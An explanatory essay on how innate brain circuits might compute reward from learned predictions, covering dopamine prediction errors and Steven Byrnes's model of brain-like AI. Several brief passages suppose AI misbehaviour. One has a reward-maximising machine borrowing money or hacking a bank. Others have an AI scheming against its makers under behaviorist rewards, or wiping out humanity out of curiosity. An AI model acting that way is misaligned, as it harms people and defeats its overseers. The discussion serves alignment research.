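# Innate reward computed from the brain's learned predictions

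## Background: reward, value and the brain's two subsystems

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments which actions to take. Textbooks usually define reward as a function of the state of the world and the action taken. In an animal, part of the brain has to compute the reward, and neuroscientists have not settled how it does so. Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, proposes that genetically fixed circuits deep in the brain compute reward partly from predictions that the rest of the brain has learned. If he is right, a thought alone can bring reward or punishment before anything happens outside the brain. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus on this hypothesis.

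### Reward, value and the error between forecasts

The standard mathematical description of a learner's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), a single number for how good that step was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects what happens next. For a rat in a maze, the state is its position, the actions are steps in the open directions, and R is zero everywhere except at the food.

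Reward by itself gives the rat little to go on. A wrong turn at the first junction costs nothing until the rat meets a dead end many steps later, and by then it has no obvious way to tell which choice was the bad one. The usual remedy is to learn a value for each state, a forecast of all the reward still to come from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over what might happen, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, food worth 1 that is two steps away adds 0.81 to the value of the present position. Value therefore rises with every step towards the food, even though reward is zero along nearly the whole route.

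The rat does not start out with correct values and has to estimate them. It could wait until the end of each run and compare the total with its forecast, but then it would have to remember every position along the way. There is a cheaper method. If the forecasts are right, the value of one state should equal, on average, the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state. Any gap between the two is an error the rat can use at once:

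δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error, a form of reward prediction error. After each step the learner shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose the rat rounds a corner and sees the corridor where it found food yesterday. It hasn't eaten yet, so r = 0. Let γ = 1, and let the position before the corner have a value of 0.2 and the position after it 0.8. Then δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The error is positive even without a reward because the forecast has improved. If the rat shifts V(s) by a tenth of the error, the earlier position's value rises to 0.26. Over many runs it approaches 0.8, and the error at the corner approaches zero. If the rat instead steps back before it has learned anything, δ is −0.6 and the two errors cancel. A real reward of 0.6 at the corner would be different, because the rat could collect it again on every lap.

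So r and δ are separate quantities, and an experimenter who records something resembling δ cannot infer r from that signal alone. A positive signal may mean that reward arrived, or only that expected future reward increased.

Many learning systems have a critic and an actor. The critic learns the values and computes δ, while the actor learns which actions to choose, becoming more likely to repeat an action when a positive δ follows it. Model-based planning adds a learned model of which states follow which actions, so the agent can simulate courses of action before it moves.

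By convention, the theory also treats reward as coming from the agent's environment, even when the machinery that computes it is inside the animal's body. The "agent" includes only what it can change at will. A rat cannot choose to make hunger feel good, so the machinery that computes its reward counts as part of the environment.

### The brain regions, and dopamine as a prediction error

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, supports perception, memory and planning. The striatum lies beneath it, receives signals from across the cortex, and helps select actions and estimate their worth. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, learns which sights, sounds and smells go with danger or food. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and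 contains circuits for breathing, swallowing and quick defensive movements. The ventral tegmental area (VTA) is in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Its neurons release the chemical messenger dopamine in the striatum and the frontal cortex.

Dopamine neurons fire steadily at a few spikes per second, with occasional short bursts and pauses (Berke, 2018, *What does dopamine mean?*). "Phasic" dopamine refers to the bursts and pauses, and "tonic" dopamine to the steady firing. The idea that phasic firing is a prediction error comes from recordings in monkeys, which *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares with the equation for δ.

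In one of the tasks, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other event in between.

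The temporal-difference error behaves this way. With a juice reward of 1 and γ = 1, the juice yields δ = 1 before learning, when all values are zero. After learning, the state just before the juice has a value of 1, so the juice yields δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and its absence yields δ = −1. The light, which the monkey cannot foresee, raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so δ = 1 even though r is still zero, as at the rat's corner. Even then, each of these responses appeared in only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

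Schultz and colleagues modelled the VTA as adding two inputs, one carrying the change in forecast and the other carrying r. They took r as given, and Byrnes tries to explain what in the brain produces it and from what information.

The prediction-error reading has since gained considerable support. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, list replications across tasks, species and recording methods, and single out a causal test built on an older effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the food is no longer a surprise. Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to switch on rats' dopamine neurons in such a situation. This artificial burst took the place of the missing surprise, and the rats learned about the redundant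 cue.

Even so, Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and the error-like pattern is clearest in those that run from the VTA to the ventral (lower) part of the striatum. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, which should not happen if they signal only errors in a single number called value. In other experiments, dopamine mediated learning that involved no reward.

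Berke and his group found a different complication when they measured dopamine release rather than the firing of the cells. In rats working for rewards, release in the ventral striatum rose as the reward drew near and tracked value itself from moment to moment. Berke suspects that the endings of dopamine neurons control part of this release locally, independently of the cell bodies. He also warns that the common practice of subtracting a baseline from each trial can make a value signal look like an error signal.

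The learning rule is in dispute too. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that earlier models assume a ready-made set of internal timers for each stimulus, which does not scale. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a study of mice from February 2026, reports that the speed of learning per trial is proportional to the time between rewards. Giving mice more pairings of cue and reward in the same amount of time therefore did not increase their learning, although models that learn trial by trial imply that it should. The study favours a retrospective account, in which the animal works back from a reward to its likely causes.

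These findings cast doubt on the claim that dopamine conveys only δ, computed over one value. They cast much less doubt on the premise that animals learn from reward, which is also part of the retrospective account. Any of the rival theories would still need to explain where that reward comes from.

### Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes starts his answer by dividing the brain into two parts. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter he last revised in January 2026 in his online series on brain-like AI, he sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful through experience within its lifetime. The regions that do so form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum, and which he estimates is more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The rest is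 the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

On this view, the Steering Subsystem evolved as a collection of specific rules for specific cases, much like tax software. One rule raises goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth and fertility. Some of these rules work without any learning. For example, mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

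Other rules send training signals to the Learning Subsystem, and the most important of these signals is reward. Byrnes uses reward to explain how broadly similar learning machinery can produce either a human or a squirrel. A squirrel's brainstem might issue reward for burying nuts in autumn and a human's for gaining status, just as the same learning algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on which game's reward its programmer supplies. He calls the sources of such reward innate drives, or primary rewards, and distinguishes them from explicit goals. An explicit goal such as "I want to get out of debt" arises from innate drives and a great deal of learned content, and no circuit for it exists at birth.

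An expanding dark shape overhead often means a hawk, so a mouse does well to flee the first time it sees one. Byrnes argues that the genome cannot build this reflex by connecting it to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns from scratch. Some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but the genes cannot specify in advance which ones. The reflex therefore needs its own detector, wired before any learning. In vision, Byrnes assigns that job to the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. He points to a similar doubling in taste, which has one processing centre in the brainstem and another in the cortex.

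Unlike a hawk, debt has no characteristic look, taste or sound that a brainstem detector could pick up. The cortical neurons that represent it are arranged differently in each person, and many people have no such neurons. Fixed circuits therefore have no access to the concept, and Byrnes says the same of popularity, school grades and soy sauce. Yet people lose sleep over debt, so something must carry the relevant information to circuits that cannot represent it. Byrnes gives this role to learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors.

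The argument depends on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, which Byrnes acknowledges is disputed. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as opponents. These opponents hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. If they are right, the genome might wire a drive to an innate concept in the cortex. Soy sauce and school grades are far too recent for evolution to have prepared a module for them, so their appeal has to be explained by learning on either view. But a believer in modules could well claim that the concept of popularity is innate, since social standing mattered to our ancestors long before money existed.

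Byrnes also claims that every human motive, from hunger to the wish for justice, traces back to the Steering Subsystem. He draws an analogy with MuZero, a program that learned to play board games by planning with a learned model. In the same announcement, he remarks that if MuZero's reward were permanently set to zero, it would make random moves forever. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. He expects humans to have similar groups of cells, but this is an extrapolation.

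The scheme somewhat resembles the "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. MacLean divided the brain into three stacked layers, a "reptilian" brain, a limbic system and a neocortex, and held that they had evolved in that order. Neuroscientists have discarded the theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish, though he admits the resemblance. He divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that do not, and thinks both are ancient. Even fruit flies send smell signals along two routes, one to a structure that learns and one to a structure that supports innate responses. Byrnes also puts the amygdala and the hypothalamus in different subsystems, although MacLean grouped them together. Most of the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, belong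 to the Learning Subsystem in Byrnes's scheme and to the lowest layer in MacLean's.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes came to this neuroscience through a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the opening chapter of his series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, treats as not yet built. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that would use learning and decision algorithms similar to the human brain's and, by definition, could do everything human intelligence can. He thinks the brain runs some still undiscovered variety of model-based reinforcement learning, and he contrasts this with today's large language models, whose abilities he attributes overwhelmingly to imitation.

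An engineer who copied the Learning Subsystem would still have to write the other subsystem, including its reward function. That function would not include the drives that evolution gave humans unless someone worked out how they operate and added them. A programmer could just as easily base the reward on a bank account balance. Byrnes calls this a "behaviorist" reward, meaning one that depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. He expects it to work well until the machine becomes competent enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website.

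## Reward over states of the world and reward over the agent's own predictions

A reward tied to a bank balance depends on a fact about the world, so a machine would get the same reward whatever it was thinking. Byrnes claims that much of human reward does depend on what the person is thinking. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of someone who hears a confusing remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The realisation is rewarding at once, although nothing in the room has changed. Defining a reward like this requires specifying the inputs to the calculation.

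### Three definitions

State-based reward is the textbook form:

r = R(s, a)

Here s is the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can detect it. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only incomplete observations, but the reward is normally still a function of the underlying state.

Observation-based reward depends on sensor readings, written o:

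r = R(o)

Anything that produces the same readings produces the same reward, so a perfect fake is worth as much as the real thing.

Prediction-based reward depends on what the agent has learned to expect:

r = f(p(thought), b)

The thought is whatever the agent's learned world-model is representing at that moment, which may be a perception, a memory, a plan or something imagined. Each entry in the vector p is a learned forecast of one innate signal, such as a sweet taste or a flinch. The term b is what innate circuits sense directly about the body and its surroundings, such as pain or low blood sugar. The function f combines p and b and does not change with learning. The genome specifies f in an animal, and a programmer would write it in a machine.

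Byrnes proposes that reward depends on both b and p. The function f always receives b, which can sometimes determine the reward alone. For example, a stubbed toe hurts no matter what the person was thinking about. In some cases, he claims, p affects the reward even when b contains no relevant signal.

In one of Byrnes's examples, the genome can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for a spider that a person only has reason to believe is nearby. A state-based reward might be −1 whenever a real spider is within a metre, and an observation-based reward might be −1 whenever the innate detector fires. A prediction-based reward could be r = −max(p, b), where b is 1 when the detector is firing and 0 otherwise, and p is a learned forecast between 0 and 1 that it is about to fire. Byrnes gives no such formula. Taking the larger of the two is a simple way to let b alone set the reward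 when the detector is firing.

| Situation | State-based | Observation-based | Prediction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real spider in view | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plastic spider in view | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Real spider under the bed, where the person saw it go (p = 0.6) | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| No spider, but the person believes there is one under the bed (p = 0.6) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Real spider nearby that the person knows nothing about (p = 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

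The prediction-based reward differs from the observation-based one only when the agent believes something beyond what it senses. That belief can make the reward match the world better, as with the real spider under the bed, or worse, as with the imaginary one.

### Why this is not just value

An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans can also assign a low value to a spider it cannot see, because it applies its value function to imagined situations. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the reward function as "a thing in the world" and desires as defined on the agent's model of the world, with a learning process that continually tries to match the two. On this view, a thought can have a high or low value, but learning still corrects that value against reward.

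The difference shows up over time. Suppose the thought of a spider under the bed resembles the sight of a spider closely enough to start with a value of −0.6. Under the observation-based reward, the person has the thought, no spider appears, and r = 0. If nothing else of note follows, the prediction error is δ = 0 + 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6. A learner that shifts its value by a tenth of the error moves to −0.54. After twenty such occasions the value is about −0.07, and the learner has learned that an unseen spider is harmless. As Byrnes puts it, a person with this kind of reward could close their eyes and feel better.

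With the prediction-based reward, the thought itself produces a reward of r = −0.6, so δ = −0.6 + 0 − (−0.6) = 0 and the value does not change. Byrnes describes the generalisation as "upstream" of the reward signal. The resemblance between seen and unseen spiders affects the reward, so later learning does not erase this generalisation.

The argument works only if p persists, but p is also a learned prediction. If twenty suspected spiders fail to appear, p might fall along with the value, so the argument depends heavily on how the brain trains p. Hidden spiders also sometimes crawl out and bite. If this happens often enough, a planner with no prediction-based reward will keep avoiding them because it expects pain. The example therefore shows a possible use for prediction-based reward, but people's lasting fear of unseen spiders is weak evidence that they have it.

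### Behaviorist reward and some hard cases

Behaviorist rewards, like the one tied to a bank balance, don't depend on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes named them after behaviorism, an early and mid-twentieth-century school of psychology that, by his account, which he admits is a caricature, studied only behavior, not thoughts or feelings.

State-based reward is behaviorist if "state" covers only things outside the agent's mind. Observation-based reward is usually behaviorist too, since cameras and taste buds respond to the world, unless a sensor monitors the agent's own thinking. A reward that depends on p is non-behaviorist by definition. In *The technical alignment problem*, a later chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes imagines a system that inspects an AI's internal activity and adjusts its reward based on what it finds. He regards the brain's learned predictors as a rudimentary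 system of this kind. He argues elsewhere that behaviorist rewards would lead a capable AI to scheme against its makers.

A reward based on a game's score is state-based if the program reads the score from the game's memory, and observation-based if it reads the score from the pixels on the screen. Both kinds are behaviorist, because a player who scores by accident gets the same points as one who planned the move.

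Rewards learned from human ratings are harder to classify. Engineers collect people's judgements of a chatbot's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model's scores for new answers then serve as the chatbot's reward. This reward is a learned prediction, but it is the reward model's prediction rather than the agent's own, so it does not fit f(p, b). In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes classes these rewards as behaviorist because the reward model's input is the text the chatbot produces. Two chatbots that reach the same answer by different reasoning get the same score if only the answer goes to the reward model.

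Hunger raises the question of what counts as "outside". In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin define reward as a reduction in bodily need. Each bodily variable hᵢ, such as blood glucose or temperature, has an ideal level hᵢ*. The overall need, or drive, is the distance from the ideal:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

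The reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

The exponents n and m set how steeply the drive rises with distance. For one variable with n = 2 and m = 1, a mouthful that restores one unit takes a very hungry animal from a deficit of 4 to a deficit of 3, for a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. An animal with a deficit of 2 gets only 4 − 1 = 3 from the same mouthful. The same food can therefore bring different rewards, even though the calculation doesn't use the animal's thoughts. Blood glucose is inside the animal but outside the part that learns and decides, so it belongs with b. Homeostatic reward in this basic form is state-based, and it counts as behaviorist even though no onlooker could see the animal's glucose level.

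Food takes a long time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates a mouthful's effect on the body from its taste and other sensory qualities, and computes reward from that estimate. They allow that the animal may either learn or inherit the link between taste and effect. If the animal learns it, its reward already depends on a learned prediction. But food in the mouth still triggers that prediction, and Byrnes needs predictions that also respond to the thought of food.

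Curiosity is the familiar case in which a reward depends on the agent's own predictor. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace its use in reinforcement learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. A common version gives the agent a model that forecasts its next observation, and pays it for being wrong:

r = η ‖x̂ − x‖²

Here x̂ is the forecast, x is what the agent then observes, and η scales the reward. Suppose a robot expects a room to have a brightness of 0.2 and finds 0.9. With η = 1, it earns 0.49. On its next visit it expects 0.8 and earns 0.01. The room and the robot's actions are the same on both visits, and only the robot's knowledge has changed. Curiosity reward is therefore non-behaviorist, and Byrnes cites it as one of the rare examples in mainstream research. It helped researchers build agents that could win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare early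 on that a learner without curiosity has almost nothing to learn from.

Curiosity reward shows that a reward can depend on a learned predictor and still work in practice. It gives only limited support to Byrnes's theory of the brain, because it depends on the gap between a prediction and an observation. A curious robot has to enter a room to find out that its prediction was wrong, whereas on Byrnes's account imagining the room could be enough to produce reward. Byrnes thinks a developing AI may need curiosity, but he doesn't recommend it as a safe design, because he thinks a sufficiently curious AI might wipe out humanity to make space for computers calculating digits of π. He suggests turning the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough to do without it.

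### Does a larger state make the distinction disappear?

A critic could accept all these examples and still deny that prediction-based reward is a separate kind of reward, because the state in R(s, a) can include anything, even the agent's brain.

The objection is easy to state formally. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sets out a formalism that separates the states of the environment from the agent's internal states, and the same separation is useful here. Let e be the state of everything outside the learner, including its body, and let i be the learner's complete internal state, meaning both its current activity and the strength of every connection. The thought and the predictors are part of i, and b depends on e. Once e and i are known, so is the reward:

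f(p(thought), b) = R̃(e, i)

R̃ is a state-based reward over a larger state. A curiosity reward can be written the same way, as can any other reward that depends on the physical condition of the agent and its world.

The standard theory allows reward to depend on the agent's own predictions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), notes that some of what makes up a state could "even be entirely mental or subjective", such as being unsure where an object is or having just been surprised. Actions can also be mental, such as choosing what to think about. Byrnes writes that standard formalisms, including the POMDP, do not even acknowledge non-behaviorist rewards. That is a fair description of how people usually apply them, but too strong as a claim about what they can express. He has granted that one could call his scheme a normal Markov decision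 process in which having thoughts is part of the state or the action, but he answers that most people in machine learning would not think of it that way.

Placing reward inside the animal is not new either. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual diagram, in which the outside world gives the agent its reward, seriously misleading for animals. They divide the environment into external and internal parts, and place the "critic" that generates primary reward (not the critic that learns values) in the internal part, within the organism. On their view, all rewards are internal. The distinctive feature of Byrnes's account must therefore be the input to the reward calculation, rather than its location.

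One reply to the critic is that f stays fixed while p keeps changing. Suppose f multiplies hunger by the forecast of a sweet taste. On Monday, a hungry child who has never tasted a bun walks past a bakery with a forecast of 0.05. By Friday, after several buns, the forecast is 0.8. The street, the smell and the hunger are the same, but the reward is sixteen times as large. The critic can correctly say that Friday's state is different because the child's brain is different. But a state that includes every connection in the brain is less useful, because the child is never in the same state twice and any change in the predictors changes the reward for a situation whose value the child has already learned.

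This is a practical difficulty, and curiosity reward has it too. Engineers handle it by letting the learner generalise across similar states, so the standard theory can still cover a reward that depends on shifting predictions. But because the predictions shift, someone who records only the child's surroundings and behaviour, and fits a single fixed R(s, a) to them, will get the reward wrong.

Another reply is that the agent can change p by thinking, which does not fit neatly with the convention that reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto adopt this convention because how reward is computed defines the task. The function f fits the convention, but the agent largely controls its thoughts and partly controls p. A hungry person can slightly raise their forecast of eating by imagining bread, but cannot raise it as high as the forecast of someone lifting a slice to their mouth.

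A rat that walks to food is rewarded only if the food is there, whereas a person can earn reward by imagining something, whatever the state of the outside world. Here too, the critic can treat thinking as an action that affects reward, as walking does, so both cases have the form R(s, a). But the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer who wants a robot to fetch things.

The best reply is that although R̃ and f(p, b) assign the same reward in every case, only f(p, b) gives evolution a way to build the reward function. To write out R̃ directly, the genome would have to pick out the neurons that represent a spider under the bed or a debt, and it cannot do this for either. It can instead specify a small set of predictors in known places, assign each of them one innate signal to forecast, and connect their outputs to f. Learning then links concepts to these forecasts.

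Singh and colleagues use a simulation to show how the limits of a reward function matter. They treat evolution as a search for the reward function that gives the highest average fitness over a range of possible environments. In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The locations of food and water vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime. The agent's fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

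The best of these functions gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding did badly because the agent neglected food. The reward could not include the water's location, because the researchers had left it out and no single location would have been right in every environment. The agent had to learn the location, and its values came to reflect what it learned.

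Each brain has to learn about debt, just as it has to learn where the water is. Singh and colleagues describe the reward function as capturing what is constant across environments, and learned values as capturing the rest. Byrnes adds that learned forecasts of innate signals also affect the reward. Singh and colleagues' definitions allow this, because a reward function takes the agent's state as its input, and what that state includes can depend on how the agent is built. Their hunger-and-thirst simulation does not test Byrnes's idea, since its reward functions took only hunger and thirst as inputs.

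The critic is therefore right about the mathematics. Prediction-based reward does not need a new theory of reinforcement learning, and the form of R(s, a) alone cannot show whether brains have it. The remaining claim is that learned predictors supply input to a fixed reward calculation. This has consequences that an ordinary R(s, a) over the outside world and the body does not. Reward should differ between two people in the same surroundings and bodily condition who are thinking different things. It should also change when someone alters only the learned predictions. And because f also takes b as an input, a sudden change in the body could change the reward for a thought before the animal has had a chance to relearn the thought's value. Testing any of these would require separating reward from value, and a burst of dopamine at the thought of a meal would not be enough to do that.

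## How fixed circuits could judge a learned thought

An experiment that separates reward from value needs a specific mechanism to test. Byrnes describes one in the middle chapters of his series, using the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. In his hypothetical example, he ate a slice two years ago, loved it, and has wanted another ever since. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for this particular cake, but on his account, innate circuits help explain why the thought of it makes his mouth water and makes him go to the telephone. He currently believes the brain works this way but says he has no decisive proof.

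### One cycle, from thought to verdict

The cycle starts in what Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. It settles on one thought at a time, because each thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and two patterns would interfere. The senses and knowledge limit the options. A person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot see one there, and nobody can picture an octagon that is spinning and motionless at once. Past learning about which thoughts went well also influences which one comes next. Suppose the next thought is "I'll ring the bakery and order a prinsesstårta".

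Thought Assessors then score the thought. Each one is a learned predictor of a single innate signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying. Byrnes's estimates of their number range from dozens to thousands. An assessor can draw on any activity in the cortex, including activity unrelated to current movement or sensation. Byrnes gives the example of an adult who can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain, because the crying assessor has learned to associate that thought with crying. People cannot cry at will the way they can wiggle a thumb.

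The assessors' outputs together form the scorecard. One entry, the valence guess, predicts the overall verdict on the thought rather than a particular taste or bodily reaction.

The scorecard goes down to the Steering Subsystem, where fixed circuits combine it with what the hypothalamus and brainstem sense directly, such as pain, nausea or low blood sugar. These circuits release hormones, start salivation and set the final valence. In the notation r = f(p(thought), b), the scorecard is p, the direct readings are b, and the fixed circuits compute f.

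If the final valence is positive, the thought persists, leads to further thoughts and drives any movement that is part of it, so the hand reaches for the telephone. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and another takes its place. People therefore make many decisions by comparing thoughts one after another, as when someone decides to go to the gym, then thinks of the café and goes there instead. Rats may do something similar. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found that the activity represented first one path and then the other.

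At the end of the cycle, the Steering Subsystem sends each assessor a signal showing what its output should have been. When Byrnes first lifted the cake to his mouth, his assessors predicted something mildly pleasant. The taste then triggered a much stronger reaction through the brainstem, and the mismatch changed the assessors' connections so that later thoughts of the cake scored higher. The Thought Generator also learns, becoming more likely to produce thoughts that receive a positive evaluation.

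### Why the thought has to pass through a scorecard

The genome cannot connect the hypothalamus to the neurons that represent prinsesstårta, for the same reason that it cannot connect a hawk reflex to the visual cortex. But it can place a small group of cells in the amygdala, connect them to the circuit that produces goosebumps, and wire in a return signal that reaches them whenever goosebumps occur. Learning then determines which thoughts activate these cells. According to Byrnes, everyone has a goosebumps predictor in the same place, though nobody has one for debt.

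One of Byrnes's readers suspected that this account was circular. If the scorecard is learned, it needs training signals from the Steering Subsystem, but the Steering Subsystem seems to need the scorecard first to detect what is going on. Byrnes answered by comparing the scorecard to a school report on which the subjects are fixed and only the grading is learned. A teaching assistant starts by giving marks at random, and a professor corrects the worst mistakes until the marks make sense.

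Training the assessors is easier for the fixed circuits than judging thoughts, because the correction comes after the fact. A circuit that detects an electric shock only has to signal, once the shock has arrived, that the assessor for freezing in fear should have been active a moment earlier. It does not have to predict the shock, so the fixed circuits can begin training the assessors before the scorecard contains anything useful.

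### Predicting the next fraction of a second

The basic component is a short-term predictor, which Byrnes describes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* (revised January 2026). He imagines someone on a golf course who often hears a shout of "Fore!" and gets hit in the face half a second later. Soon the shout alone makes the person flinch.

A short-term predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain. The context is all the signals it can use as evidence, most of them irrelevant. The output is its forecast, which here triggers the flinch. The supervisor is the signal it has to predict, here the blow. In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens the connections to the output from context signals that tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum contains around 300,000 predictors of this general kind, which make up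 for delays elsewhere in the nervous system by sending signals early.

This is supervised learning, in which the correction specifies what the output should have been. Reinforcement learning needs less information, since a reward of −1 shows that something went wrong but not what would have been better. Supervised learning is therefore much faster where it is possible. It works for flinching because the blow shows that a flinch was needed. A mathematician whose proof has failed gets no such correction and has to proceed by trial and error.

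An innate detector for rapidly growing shapes could also trigger a flinch and would work from the first day of life. Byrnes expects animals to have both this detector and the learned predictor. The learned predictor can pick up cues new to the species, such as the low roof of a particular cave, and use concepts, such as knowing that one is playing golf.

A reader of that chapter doubted that innate and learned circuits are so cleanly divided. The genome might give a few neurons in a learning network special starting connections, which would guide the network until learning took over. The reader pointed to newborn opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. Byrnes replied that the hypothalamus and brainstem might control this behavior alone, since infant rats appear to suckle normally without a cortex after surgery. He also argued that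 the special starting connections would change little, because nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning.

His reply holds for cake and debt, because the genome could not supply starting connections for either, but it is weaker for parents, rivals and snakes. If some part of the cortex already has a rough innate link to one of these, a drive could reach the concept without any scorecard.

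### How a loop extends the forecast

Planning lunch requires a forecast that reaches further ahead than 0.3 seconds. Byrnes's solution is to use the predictor's own output as its supervisory signal most of the time.

His example is the production of digestive enzymes, which ideally begins before a meal. A predictor forecasts how much enzyme the body needs, and a fixed circuit controls how the forecast is used. Usually the circuit is in defer mode. It triggers production of the forecast amount and returns that same amount as the supervisory signal. In override mode, it sets the amount itself, regardless of the forecast. It does this if food is already in the mouth and there is too little enzyme. It also sets the amount to zero if enzyme production has gone on for a long time and no food has come.

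Let F(c) be the predictor's output in context c, and let α be the learning rate. When the circuit overrides with a value R, the predictor learns by

F(c) ← F(c) + α[R − F(c)]

When the circuit defers, the supervisory signal is simply the output a moment later, in the next context c′:

F(c) ← F(c) + α[F(c′) − F(c)]

The second rule is temporal-difference learning with zero reward and no discounting. If the context stays the same, F(c′) = F(c) and nothing changes. If the context changes, the earlier output moves towards the later one, which is usually based on better information. The predictor stops changing only when its output is steady from one moment to the next and matches the override when it comes. To meet both conditions, it has to predict the next override as early as the context allows, even ten minutes ahead. Byrnes calls the whole loop a long-term predictor.

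A well-known weakness of temporal-difference learning is that information can travel back only one step per experience. With steps of 0.3 seconds, learning to look forward to a holiday a month away would take nearly nine million holidays, far more than people need. Byrnes replies that some thoughts last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is present both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite. Because F is a single function, an override that raises its output for this idea at the first bite also raises it on the next bus ride, so one lunch can be enough for learning.

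Thoughts also interrupt one another, which creates a different problem. Someone working on an equation may be wondering whether to take the square root of both sides when an alarm reminds them of an appointment. Under the second rule, the value of the appointment would then change the learned value of taking the square root. In June 2026 Byrnes addressed this by proposing that learning in the striatum pauses briefly when something new captures attention. The pause would also let someone leave a half-finished plan and return to it later without having learned that the plan was worthless.

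Byrnes uses a story by the psychotherapist David Burns as a case in which the context hardly changes. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and his drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He stood there terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not return. Byrnes suggests that the assessors kept predicting danger until a brainstem circuit overrode them and lowered his heart rate and stress hormones, which corrected the prediction. The story fits the model, but it is a single recollection, and Byrnes has called this reading speculation on top of speculation.

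### Overriding the valence guess

The valence guess has the same kind of loop. Byrnes imagines being cold and going upstairs for a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs he is no warmer, and nothing innate registers an improvement, but he keeps walking because the guess is positive and the fixed circuits defer to it. Once the sweater is on, warmth triggers an override, which updates the guess. The circuits can treat each signal differently, so they might defer to the valence guess while overriding the forecast of goosebumps.

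A simple formula shows what an override can do. It is an illustration and not Byrnes's own:

v = (1 − k)g + k(h − n)s

Here v is the final valence, g is the valence guess and s is the predicted sweetness. Hunger h and nausea n each run from 0 to 1, and the Steering Subsystem senses both directly. The weight k is 0 when the fixed circuits defer completely and 1 when they override completely. Byrnes expects something closer to a weighted average than an all-or-nothing switch. In each row of the table, the guess starts at 0.5, and the last column gives the next guess at a learning rate of 0.1.

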